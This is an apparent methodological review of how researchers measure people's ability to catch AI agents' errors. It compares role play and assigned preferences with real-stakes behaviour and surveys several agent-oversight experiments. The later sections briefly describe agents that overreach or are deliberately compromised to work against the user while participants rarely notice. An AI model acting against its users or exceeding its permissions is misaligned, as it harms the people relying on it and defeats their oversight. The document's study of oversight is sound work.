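Some people apply other people's preferences as part of their job. An executive assistant checks whether a flight will suit the boss, and a compliance officer checks whether it follows the company's travel policy. Social media moderators apply rules they may disagree with. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, were 300 pages long. If an oversight tool is meant for people like these, assigning preferences to participants is the realistic design, and asking them how they like to fly would not test the skill the job requires.

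The assignment still has to resemble the job. An assistant may have worked for the same person for years and can ask about anything unclear, while a compliance officer has training and can look up the policy. An online participant who reads three lines about someone's preferences and then judges 40 bookings has none of these advantages, but she has much less to remember.

Professional experience does not guarantee that someone will use another person's preferences well. *End-of-Life Care Decision-Making in Stroke* describes an experiment in which clinicians read about invented critically ill patients. Their recommendations were no different when they had also read what the patient valued. Shalowitz and colleagues cite several studies in which physicians predicted patients' wishes less accurately than surrogates did.

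The written record can be wrong too. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study of several hospitals in which the care orders in medical records matched patients' expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time. So the right answer key depends on the overseer's job. A compliance officer is supposed to enforce the policy as written, so the policy can serve as the key. An assistant is supposed to book what the boss would accept, and her notes might still list "no flights before nine" long after the boss has started to prefer getting home for dinner. To find out whether the assistant catches the agent's mistakes, the researcher would have to ask the boss.

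## Role play, set tasks and vignettes compared with real behaviour

An assistant who lets the wrong flight through has to answer to her boss, but a study participant who makes the same mistake in a role play affects no real traveller. Researchers in computer security, web search and social science have tested how much this difference matters. They compared role play, set tasks and hypothetical choices with situations where people used their own accounts, pursued their own questions or made decisions with real consequences. None of these experiments involved an AI agent.

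### Other people's passwords

The closest parallel to the flight study is an experiment on online banking. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one bank to log in several times while signs that the site might be fake grew more obvious. Nineteen played a doctor using a test account. Another 20 played the same doctor, but their instructions added that the doctor wanted to keep the password out of the wrong hands. The other 28 used their own accounts.

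The researchers first removed the lock icon and the "https" that indicate a secure connection. Next they removed the picture that the bank shows each customer to prove the site is genuine, and put a maintenance notice in its place. Finally, they replaced the password page with a full-page browser warning that advised against continuing. The table shows how many people withheld the password at each stage. The totals fall because the researchers dropped people whose responses they couldn't verify.

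| | Role play | Role play with security paragraph | Own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lock and "https" missing** | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 27 |
| **Picture missing** | 0 of 18 | 0 of 17 | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| **Warning page** | 8 of 18 (44%) | 5 of 17 (29%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |

Even after the warning page, 56% of the plain role players entered the password, as did 71% of those with the security paragraph and 36% of the own-account users. The researchers counted how many signs each person ignored before withholding the password. Own-account users ignored fewer signs than the role players as a whole (P = 0.037), but they did not differ significantly from the plain role players alone (P = 0.184).

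Role play probably made people less careful, but the experiment was too small to show by how much. At the warning page, the gap between own-account users and all role players was 27 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 1 to 52.

The security paragraph is the closest thing in this experiment to an assigned preference, because participants learned from it what the doctor wanted. It had no detectable benefit. People who read it withheld the password less often than the plain role players, though the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.489). Schechter and colleagues suggest that the paragraph may have been too subtle, or that the longer instructions made participants more aware that they were playing a part. A participant could likewise read in a travel profile what the user wants and still not act on it.

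### Noticing a problem and acting on it

To catch a bad booking, a participant has to notice the problem and then object to it. If she notices a share n of the bad bookings and objects to a share w of those she notices, then

hit rate = n × w

The browser warning filled the screen, so nearly everyone must have noticed it, and the groups probably differed in w, their willingness to act. Almost nobody seems to have noticed the missing lock, so having a real password at risk made no difference there.

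Schechter and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Whalen and Inkpen gave people invented login and credit card details and asked them to treat the data as their own. Many did not check whether web pages were secure until the researchers told them to, and some explained that "it was not their own data".

If role play mainly lowers w, it could still be useful for comparing tools. Suppose a summary raises the share of early departures that people notice from 50% to 70%. The hit rate would rise from 45% to 63% for travellers who object to 90% of the bad bookings they notice, and from 30% to 42% for role players who object to only 60%. The role-play study would understate both hit rates and report a tool effect of 12 points instead of 18, but it would still rank the summary first. Schechter and colleagues similarly suggest that role play may suit comparisons between security mechanisms,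 provided every group plays the same role.

The ranking is less reliable if the tools themselves change people's willingness to object. A strongly worded warning might do this, and it might affect people with something to lose more than role players. In the banking experiment, the gap between own-account users and role players was 8 points when the picture was missing and 27 points at the warning page. These figures don't isolate the effect of the warning page, because everyone saw the signs in the same order and earlier ones may have made people suspicious. But they don't support the assumption that role play biases every result by the same amount.

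### Who took part and what the setting encouraged

Schechter and colleagues excluded 21 volunteers, including three who refused to sign the consent form because of security concerns and five who could not remember their passwords or security answers. Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, argued that these five might have wanted an excuse not to log in. If so, the study lost up to eight of its most cautious volunteers and overstated how often customers ignore warnings. A reader who had reviewed the original paper replied that people who worry about privacy do not necessarily watch for security signs, and that forgetting a password is common.

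The forgotten passwords could also have affected the comparison between groups, because role players had a password on paper and could not claim to have forgotten it. If some of the five people who said they had forgotten theirs were avoiding the risk, the own-account group lost cautious people, and the true effect of role play may be larger than the study found.

The researchers also dropped three own-account users at the warning page because they said they had entered their passwords but the monitoring software indicated that they had not. Counting them as having withheld the password would lower the share who entered it from 36% to 32%, and counting them as having entered it would raise the share to 44%.

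Patrick objected mainly to the setting. People in experiments tend to do what they think the researcher wants, concentrate on finishing the task and defer to authority. These volunteers had answered an advertisement asking for help to improve online banking, and anyone who refused to log in could not complete the task. The risks also increased gradually, which may have made it easier to carry on. Patrick proposed hiding the login inside another task, such as preparing an investment plan that required participants to look up their savings.

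All three groups faced these pressures, so the objection casts more doubt on the absolute rates than on the difference between groups. Schechter and colleagues acknowledge that the university setting may have made participants feel safe, but point out that being observed may have made them more careful. In an oversight study, the wish to please the researcher would probably have the opposite effect, because the participant's task is to find bad bookings and she may flag too many in trying to help.

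Patrick also complained that nobody had checked whether participants thought they were taking a risk. The same reader answered that people's failure to recognise the risk was what the study was meant to find. The reason customers give away their passwords does not matter for estimating how often they do it, but a designer choosing between a clearer warning and better education would need to know it.

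*The Lab Study Troubles* (2011), a summary by LERSSE, a security research group at the University of British Columbia, describes similar problems in a later study. What participants did in the laboratory differed strongly from what they said they would do in everyday life. They attributed the difference to the laboratory and the security it offered. Their explanation is plausible, but the study compared their actual behaviour only with their own predictions, and people may overestimate how careful they are at home.

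### Payment as a stand-in for personal risk

Researchers can't ethically let strangers steal participants' passwords, so some put money at risk instead. In *Tracking Risky Behavior On The Web* (Kelley and Bertenthal, 2015), 173 online workers decided whether it was safe to log in to 16 simulated websites, half of which were unsafe. Their bonus shrank as they took longer. Logging in to an unsafe site added a 10-second delay, while turning away from a safe one added 20 seconds.

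Participants were poor at telling encrypted sites from unencrypted ones (mean sensitivity, d′ = 0.41) and real web addresses from fake ones (mean d′ = 0.34). They also had a strong tendency to log in regardless of what the screen showed.

The payment scheme encouraged this tendency. Safe and unsafe sites were equally common, so if the delays were the only costs, the rule for the best threshold gives

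β* = 20/10 = 2

A participant who wanted the largest bonus should have turned away only when what she saw was at least twice as likely on an unsafe site as on a safe one. Someone protecting a real bank account would usually lose far more from a stolen password than from turning away from a safe site, so she should turn away on much weaker evidence. The time pressure may also have made participants worse at telling safe sites from unsafe ones by discouraging them from looking closely. Paying participants gives them a stake, but it matches the user's stake only if the penalties reflect what the user would lose.

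People were also more accurate on familiar sites when the connection was encrypted and less accurate when it was not, as they would be if they simply logged in to sites they knew. With fake addresses, familiarity helped participants who had more technical knowledge, perhaps because they knew what the real address looked like. Familiarity with an airline could lead a traveller to approve its bookings without reading them, or help her spot that one leaves from the wrong airport. A participant who has only read a description of the user has little familiarity that could have either effect.

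### Searches people choose for themselves

Assigned work can also change how long people spend searching. Russell and Grimes's *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks* describes a study that Google ran in 2005, in which 401 people did web searches in their usual surroundings, typically at home. Some tasks were set questions, such as finding the address of the Stop N Shop grocery store nearest to a given zip code. For others, participants thought of something they themselves wanted to find.

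| Average per session | Self-chosen (399 sessions) | Assigned (1,188 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean time** | 287 seconds | 154 seconds |
| **Median time** | 182 seconds | 97 seconds |
| **Distinct queries** | 1.36 | 1.83 |
| **Uses of the back button** | 3.08 | 1.5 |

People spent nearly twice as long on their own searches as on assigned ones, but typed fewer different queries and returned more often to results they had already found. Russell and Grimes think people were more engaged in their own searches, and that someone with no interest in a question may settle for any plausible answer.

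The assigned tasks supplied search terms and made it clear when participants had finished. One task was to find a man's watch costing less than $200 as a gift, while a typical participant's own goal was to "find a leather jacket". Someone with such a vague goal may browse longer because she is still working out what she wants.

The kinds of search differed too. The self-chosen tasks were general web searches, while the assigned ones were for local information, products or images. Russell and Grimes left out a fourth assigned type, news searches, because people went about them so differently. Average times for the three assigned types ranged from 132 to 178 seconds, so the kind of search affects how long it takes. Even the slowest type was far quicker than the self-chosen searches, so this difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the study had no assigned general searches to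 check this.

A participant with a three-line travel profile also knows when to stop reading, while a traveller judging for herself might continue and find a problem such as a 35-minute connection. The search study makes this plausible but doesn't show it, since it measured time and behaviour rather than whether people detected errors.

Russell and Grimes still consider assigned tasks useful for testing an interface's features and finding its faults. They write that a good task must be understandable, believable and engaging enough for participants to adopt the need as their own. Some researchers try to do this by describing a whole situation with a problem to resolve, and Russell and Grimes cite a 1997 paper by Borlund on evaluating search systems as an example. In the flight study, the profile could explain that the user takes a child to nursery at eight, rather than just say that the user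 dislikes early flights. This might help participants care about the rule and apply it sensibly to cases it doesn't mention. The search study did not test whether better descriptions narrow the gap.

### Survey answers compared with votes and job interviews

Vignette surveys usually ask people for their own judgement of an invented case, so comparing their answers with real decisions tests the effect of hypothetical consequences, not of assigned preferences.

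Until 2003, some Swiss towns held secret ballots on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with details about each applicant, such as age, education and country of origin. For *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015), Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto surveyed 1,979 people from the same towns in 2014 about invented applicants with the same kinds of details. They restricted the analysis to people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such ballots.

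Each person completed ten tasks in one of five formats. Some read about one applicant at a time and others about two, either in a paragraph or in a table (known as conjoint analysis). In four formats, they accepted or rejected each applicant, and in the fifth they had to choose one of two.

The best format showed two applicants side by side in a table and let people accept or reject each one. Its estimates of how much each characteristic mattered differed from the voting results by an average of two percentage points. A paragraph about a single applicant looked most like the real leaflet, but its results matched the votes much less closely. They showed no statistically detectable effect of country of origin, which had mattered most in the votes.

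Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, compared survey answers with real behaviour more closely and got a more discouraging result. They sent 3,002 invented applications to German employers who were advertising apprenticeships and recorded which applicants the employers invited to an interview or assessment. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to take part in a survey, without revealing that they had already been in an experiment. The 480 who completed it each read a short cover letter, a CV and a school certificate for eight fictional applicants and decided whom they would invite.

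The table compares the results, using the best Swiss format.

| | Survey | Real decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Swiss voters: rejection rate** | 21% | 37% |
| **Swiss voters: effect of Turkish or Yugoslav origin on rejection, compared with Dutch** | Close to the real effect | 15 to 19 points higher |
| **German employers: invitation rate** | 59% | 54% |
| **German employers: effect of a Turkish name on invitation** | None | 7 points lower |
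| **German employers: effect of having started but not finished college** | 5 points lower | 2.8 points higher (not significant) |

The Swiss survey identified which characteristics mattered but badly underestimated how often people said no. The employers' survey came close to the overall invitation rate but got the effects of both characteristics wrong. It may have come close partly by luck, because some of its applicants were less qualified than those in the real applications.

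An oversight study can fail in the same two ways, so checking a laboratory hit rate against real use does not confirm the tool's effect.

Employers may have been reluctant to admit to discrimination, but this would not explain the result for college. Forster and Neugebauer also looked separately at people who were less inclined to give socially acceptable answers, people who spent longer on each profile and people who took surveys more seriously. None of these groups gave answers that came closer to the real decisions. Limiting the real applications to employers who had answered the survey did not improve the match either.

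They also cite earlier comparisons. Pager and Quillian found that employers who said they were open to hiring ex-offenders often did not act that way when ex-offenders applied. Petzold and Wolbring found closer agreement between what people said and did in a study about forwarding an email. Forster and Neugebauer speculate that surveys are better at predicting decisions that place little burden on the person deciding than more burdensome ones, such as spending staff time on an interview. A secret ballot places very little burden on each voter, which may be one reason the Swiss survey did better.

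### Effort and the choice of participants

Hainmueller and colleagues think respondents' effort explains much of the difference between their survey formats. The share of people who accepted every applicant was 56% when they compared two applicants in a table, 63% for two in paragraphs, 70% for one in a table and 72% for one in a paragraph. Some of these people presumably favoured all the applicants. But the researchers assigned the formats at random, so the differences suggest that some formats made people pay more attention.

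Suppose that 30% of participants in the flight study accept every booking without reading it, while the others have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The observed rates would be 56% and 14%, and d′ would fall from 1.68 to 1.23. If only 10% of participants accepted every booking unread when they had a summary, the observed hit rate would be 72%. The summary would appear to improve detection by 16 percentage points even if careful readers did equally well with both tools.

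This would be a real benefit only if travellers also gave up reading long logs in everyday life. A researcher could check for this problem by reporting how many participants accepted everything and how long they spent on each booking. The employers' survey suggests that removing the low-effort participants may not be enough.

The choice of participants also affects the results. Hainmueller and colleagues repeated the forced-choice format with students and staff at a university in Zurich, who showed no bias against Turkish or Yugoslav applicants. In this group, 14 of the 21 estimated effects differed significantly from the votes, compared with six in the main sample. Real preferences differ between groups, so a study that asks students how they like to fly may produce an accurate answer key for students but a misleading estimate for business travellers.

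### Imagined and apparently real moral choices

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested whether people do what they say they would do when a choice seems to cause harm. The researchers brought 192 students one at a time into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. They told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal electric shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students from the same population read a description of the situation and said what they would do.

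The students who only imagined the choice were twice as likely not to press the button as those who actually faced it. People don't always behave more kindly in real situations than in hypothetical ones. Bostyn and colleagues cite a study by FeldmanHall and others in which people were more willing to harm someone for money when the situation was real.

One to two weeks before the laboratory session, the students had also judged ten hypothetical dilemmas in which they could sacrifice one person to save several. Their answers did not predict who pressed the button. Among those who did press it, students who had favoured sacrificing the one person tended to act faster and feel less doubt and discomfort, according to the British Psychological Society's *Psychology's favourite moral thought experiment doesn't predict real-world behaviour*.

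However, the ten dilemmas involved people, and the laboratory choice involved mice. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024) describes a later experiment by the same group in which 438 participants faced a dilemma involving minor but real physical harm. A newer version of the paper, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, reports that hypothetical answers moderately predicted what people did. The earlier failure may therefore have come partly from comparing answers about people with a choice about mice.

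To build an answer key from genuine preferences, the researcher has to predict what each participant would accept. A question about a 6:40 departure that saves $80 may predict a participant's choices better than a question about "early flights" in general.

In the later experiment, each person faced the choice twice, and about a third switched, mainly to share the harm more equally. People may similarly judge a booking in light of earlier ones. A traveller who put up with an early flight last week might refuse another this week, and an answer key that treats each booking separately would mark one of those judgements wrong.

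### Applying the results to an AI agent's bookings

The banking customers differed from the role players in three ways besides using their own accounts. Their own passwords were at risk, they already knew the accounts and security pictures they saw, and they did not have to consult a sheet for the login details. All three differences could have affected how they behaved.

They were supposed to want the same thing, because the doctor and the customer would both prefer to keep their passwords safe. The experiment is therefore evidence that people take fewer precautions when a loss would fall on an invented person. It provides little evidence about whether they can judge by unfamiliar preferences, as Priya must when her profile includes avoiding the early flights she enjoys.

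Asking participants about their own preferences would not necessarily make them as cautious as the own-account users. If the booking is imaginary, a participant who accepts a 6:40 flight she would hate does not have to take it. She knows her own tastes and may find the task more interesting, but she has no more to lose than someone applying a profile. The employers' survey gives reason for doubt, since its participants used their own judgement on a decision they made regularly, and their answers still did not match what they did.

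The banking customers were trying to finish an errand and had not been told to look for fake websites, whereas a participant in an oversight study usually knows that some of the agent's actions are wrong and that her job is to find them. This probably makes her more alert than a traveller who glances at a confirmation email between meetings, and could offset some or all of the carelessness that comes from having nothing at stake.

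Objecting is also easier in a study than in everyday life. A participant can flag the 6:40 booking with one click and move on to the next. A traveller who refuses it has to find another flight or ask the agent to try again, and may pay more for the ticket. She might therefore accept a booking that she would flag in a study, even if her preferences and her understanding of what the agent had done were the same.

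## Oversight experiments that assigned goals or preferences

Experiments with AI agents more often assign participants a goal, such as booking a flight to Amsterdam on Tuesday, and seldom give them a full set of wishes like the flight study's profile. Some add invented facts about the user, such as a name, an address and a card number. Neither the goal nor the facts cover values, such as how much the participant would pay to avoid getting up at four in the morning, or whether she minds giving an airline her phone number. If the researchers leave these out, she has to use her own values, guess what the researchers had in mind, or ignore the question.

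An agent that books a flight for the wrong day has failed its goal, and one that enters the wrong passport number has made a factual error. Whether booking a 6:40 a.m. departure is misaligned depends on what the user values. An experiment can therefore have an exact answer key for goals and facts and still provide no evidence about whether people notice when an agent violates their wishes.

### Goals that change during the task

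*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its user a record of each step. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

In the first study, participants ran three assigned tasks at the same time and then one task of their own choosing. The assigned tasks were to add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to a shopping cart, to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The aquarium task specified two adults, children aged five and two, and four visits a year.

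Those facts allowed more than one answer. Ticket prices varied from day to day, and the three participants who noticed this wanted to use different figures, such as the average, highest or weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, so it ignored resident prices, and only two participants noticed this. A parent planning for her own family would know where they lived, but someone checking a sum for an invented family has little reason to ask.

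Participants also changed the tasks as they went along. Some added food to the order after seeing the menu, and others changed the format of the list they had asked for. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and called this "probably good enough".

The researchers adjusted their criteria to match each participant's changes. If a participant revised the plan after the agent's final answer, the researchers scored the two attempts separately. They also accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something different. By these rules, one of nine completed attempts was wrong on the pizza task, five of ten on the recipe task, and ten of twelve on the aquarium task.

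Adjusting the criteria is reasonable, because an agent that delivers what the user now wants has not failed, but it makes the answer key depend partly on what participants noticed. Someone who overlooked the residents' prices would not have asked for them, so the agent's assumption would count as correct even if that person would have objected to it. The error rates also describe the person and the agent together, so they do not show how often participants caught a mistake. The most common aquarium error, in which the agent estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find, gives a rough idea. It occurred in six attempts. Three of the six participants noticed it, and none of those three arrived at the correct answer.

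An assigned profile would have kept the key fixed, but it would also have stopped participants from revising their preferences, which is what made the key hard to fix. For example, a participant whose profile rules out early flights can't decide that one is acceptable when she sees how much it saves, as a real traveller can.

### Checking answers to set questions

The other two Magentic-UI studies removed most of this freedom. The researchers told participants to imagine that they had given the agent a question and come back after the agent had finished. Participants then judged whether the agent's answer was correct. The researchers chose questions with a right answer from AssistantBench, a set of test questions for web agents.

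Even so, the researchers had to revise the answer key for the second study. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "insufficient information to confirm", and while the study was running the researchers realised that the third response was reasonable for several questions. They decided which ones before analysing the results. The study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. But each summary came with different questions, so the checklist may have done best because its questions were easier.

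For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface that linked each item to the relevant part of the agent's record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. In each set, two answers were right and two were wrong.

When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary record. The paper expresses such differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by a standard deviation and corrects for small samples. Here g was −0.65. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, for which g was only 0.18. The averages in the paper imply these counts:

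| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers rejected** | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| **Right answers rejected** | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The hit rate was 54% with both interfaces, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Participants who missed an error were more confident in their judgement with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary record (g = 0.85).

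Each of these averages comes from only 11 or 13 judgements. The 95% confidence interval for the change in confidence is 0.01 to 1.88, and the interval for the time taken to find errors is −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero. So the evidence for the interface's main benefit is no stronger than the evidence for its main drawback.

The fixed answer key also depended on choices that users might make differently. In one AssistantBench question, the task is to compare shipping prices, and the official answer is for a parcel that is not going to a home, because choosing a home address would mean ticking an extra box. Three participants in the third study disagreed with assumptions the agent had made and would have changed them if they had been working to their own standards.

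Half of the participants thought the list of assumptions would be more useful in daily life than it was in the study. This makes sense because an assumption is most useful to know when it conflicts with something the user wants, and these participants had no use for the answers. The study may therefore have underestimated how much a list of assumptions helps people checking work they intend to use.

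### Invented personal details

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave participants a user's name, address and other personal details, all fictional, but told them little about what the user wanted. The researchers built imitation shopping, social media and video websites, each containing one manipulative design (often called a dark pattern), such as a pre-ticked box or a false deadline. Each of the 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on another eight. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about manipulation.

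Participants supervised the agent by watching a recording of it doing the task. They could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping the task. The researchers then applied a fixed criterion for avoiding each design. To avoid a confusingly worded consent box, for example, the user had to understand the wording and untick the box.

Tang and colleagues report that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in ten, a tie at 100% in four and a decline in two. The agent may also deserve much of the credit. In an earlier test without human supervisors, Operator avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five probably provide the best evidence of the supervisors' own judgement.

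| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| **Pre-selected options** | 33% | 80% |
| **Confusingly worded question** | 45% | 82% |
| **Pressure to disclose information** | 25% | 50% |
| **Optional registration that looks compulsory** | 40% | 25% |
| **Disguised information** | 20% | 33% |

Each percentage comes from about 11 people, so only the largest differences deserve much attention. Participants could also avoid a manipulative design without noticing it. They often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They reported being unaware of any manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did alone. Supervision therefore seems to have made people more willing to object but no better at recognising manipulation. Participants also lost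 nothing by skipping a task.

The criteria work only if participants hold certain values, which the researchers did not assign. But some people are happy to open an account to post a comment, and some do not mind personalised advertising. For designs meant to shame people into agreeing, the criterion is a choice "aligned with their actual preference", but participants did not state that preference before the task. If someone accepts data sharing, the researcher can't tell whether she missed the box, did not mind sharing her data, or saw no harm in sharing an invented address.

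Participants might have been more careful with their real personal details, as bank customers using their own passwords seem to have been in the experiment by Schechter and colleagues. One of Tang's participants did not want an agent to do any shopping "because it's my money", although the money in the study was not the participant's own.

*PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) used much fuller profiles, each covering 25 kinds of personal information about an invented user, including income, health and shopping habits. The researchers mainly tested how much AI models could learn about such users from the screenshots that a phone-operating agent takes as it works. They also showed each of 16 people two sets of screenshots, each with its own profile. In one set, they had blurred private details that the agent did not need. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that each kind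 of information might be exposed. They gave 13 of the 16 unblurred sets a high overall risk rating, but only 5 of the 16 blurred ones.

The profiles gave facts about the user but didn't say what the user minded revealing, and the instructions asked participants to rely on their own judgement. A rating therefore combines what a participant saw with how risky they considered it, and no rating is wrong. The researchers knew which details each set contained, so they could have asked participants to list the details they had seen and scored the lists. Instead, they compared the ratings with the AI models' performance. The models correctly worked out the private detail in 32% of the cases that participants rated as low risk or uncertain.

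Cen and colleagues conclude that people often underestimate the risk. That is plausible, but some participants may have noticed the detail and considered it unimportant, while others were unsure what an AI model could infer. The ratings are good evidence that blurring makes people perceive less risk, but they don't measure how well people detect a leak.

### Approving and refusing actions

Some experiments ask participants to decide on each action an agent proposes. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 unpaid volunteers took the role of reviewer and approved or denied an agent's requests. Each used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions. Some requests were unsafe and others legitimate, so the design can measure false alarms as well as hits.

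Two of the interfaces contained the same facts about the request, the policy and the agent's earlier actions. One listed the earlier actions chronologically, while the other linked them to the new request and showed their combined consequence. Comparing them isolates the effect of organising the information, which is hard to do when a new tool also adds information.

The two simpler interfaces did not show the policy, so people who did worse with them might have overlooked something about the request or not known which rule it broke. The same problem arises in the flight study when a summary repeats the user's wishes and the action log does not. Still, the reviewer role is realistic for someone like a compliance officer, who enforces a policy as part of the job.

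*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) combines a fixed answer key with participants' own verdicts. The researchers classified 18 actions by an AI assistant in advance, 11 as required for the work and 7 as overreach. After using the permission controls, participants reviewed the actions the assistant had carried out and marked each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". The researchers collected 121 complete submissions.

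This review is an easy way to check labels that the researchers assigned. If many participants were fine with an action labelled overreach, the label might not match what users want. But the review left out actions that participants had blocked, so anyone who blocked a useful action by mistake had no chance to say so. Because the question came afterwards, participants' answers may also reflect what they had just allowed.

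Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four oversight strategies with 48 participants in a live web environment. The strategies differed in how they divided work between user and agent and in how involved the user stayed. The agent took problematic actions less often with plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve participants' success at intervening as much once such actions were visible.

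Suppose the agent takes a problematic action in a share p of tasks, and the participant corrects a share h of those actions. The share of tasks left with an uncorrected problem is

p(1 − h)

If planning lowers p from 40% to 20% while h stays at 50%, uncorrected problems fall from 20% of tasks to 10%. Users would be better off even though they had not become better at catching mistakes. A study that reported only the final outcome could not show whether users were catching a larger share of mistakes or had fewer to catch.

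Comparing h between strategies is difficult too. Planning might prevent the obvious problems and leave only the subtle ones, so h would fall even if participants were equally alert. Recordings avoid this because everyone sees the same misaligned actions. But people who watch a recording can't change the plan, so a study that uses only recordings can't measure the benefit that Chen and colleagues found most clearly. A researcher could study both by running the live comparison first and then showing recordings of the same problems to new participants.

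### Roles with no instruction to look for problems

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied whether people notice that an agent is working against them when nobody has asked them to check. They gave 303 people jobs to do with an agent's help, such as choosing the best job candidate or dealing with a full inbox. Each person did three of nine scenarios, and the agent was compromised in every one. Participants received one of three warnings about possible risks: a notice at the start, a reminder beside each of the agent's replies, or an alert that interrupted them when a reply looked suspicious.

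Afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Among those who had seen only the notice at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". With the reminders, 20% noticed something, and with the interrupting alerts, 25% did. The abstract gives the 8.6% without mentioning the type of warning, so readers could easily mistake it for the result of the whole study. The paper also highlights a figure of 2.7%, which appears to be the share of the notice-only group who also described the problem correctly, although one passage calls this a perception rate too.

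The 8.6% is a generous hit rate because it includes people who were unsure and people who may have objected to something unrelated. The 2.7% is too strict in one respect, since it excludes managers who avoided the harm by rejecting the agent's odd choice of candidate but couldn't explain what was wrong. Every scenario contained a problem, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate. This matters most for the interrupting alerts, which may have led some people to report a problem because the alert had suggested one.

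The precision of the percentages is also unclear because the participant groups number 101, 103 and 99 in the paper's description of its method, but 183, 60 and 60 in its results tables.

The study supports the broad conclusion that people absorbed in a task rarely report problems nobody has asked them to look for. In this respect it is closer to everyday use than the Magentic-UI studies, where participants had to say whether each answer was correct. Knowing that a task was important did not seem to help much. Participants rated the medical scenario as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of its problems.

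However, the patient, the job candidates and the inbox were all invented. The role gave participants a goal, and the researchers paid them €9 an hour, but no patient would suffer if the report was wrong. The figures may therefore understate how often people notice problems in work that matters to them.

### Software defects as a comparison

People also miss an agent's mistakes for reasons other than vague preferences and low stakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. A brief listed everything the program had to do, so its correctness did not depend on personal taste. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check despite containing a defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic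 functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which results were available, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An explicit written standard was not enough to make people good at detecting defects, so a low detection rate in a preference study is weak evidence that participants did not understand or care about the preferences.

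This score also depends on programming skill, because participants had to fix each defect as well as find it. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. A detection study about flights would not require that skill, so its hit rate could be higher even if people examined the agent's work in the same way.

Results varied even more between tasks, from 8% for the hardest defect to 75% for the easiest, so an overall hit rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers plant. Likewise, in studies that assign preferences, researchers can make detection look easy by planting 6:40 departures in plain view, or hard by hiding awkward connections deep in the log.

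Repeating similar trials can change behaviour too. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their earlier results. They fixed 12 of 24 when the hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between them. The 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but it suggests that one obvious mistake can make people more careful for a short time. If a flight study showed each participant 40 bookings, an obvious error in one could make participants more likely to catch an error in the next, so the researcher would need to vary the order.

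Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. They said they checked more carefully when the work was important to them and less carefully when they were in a hurry or the AI had been doing well. An experiment in which every task is an exercise can't show how people divide their attention between work that matters to them and work that doesn't.

### Teaching a robot a known objective

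Research on robot learning shows what a researcher gains by assigning the objective. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) opens with the example of a person showing a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time but passes at varying distances from a laptop. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup.

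Their model describes a path τ by its features, such as how far it stays from the laptop. For each feature i, φᵢ(τ) is the amount of it in the path, θᵢ is how much the person values it, and βᵢ is how consistently she attends to it while demonstrating. The probability that she demonstrates a path is

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

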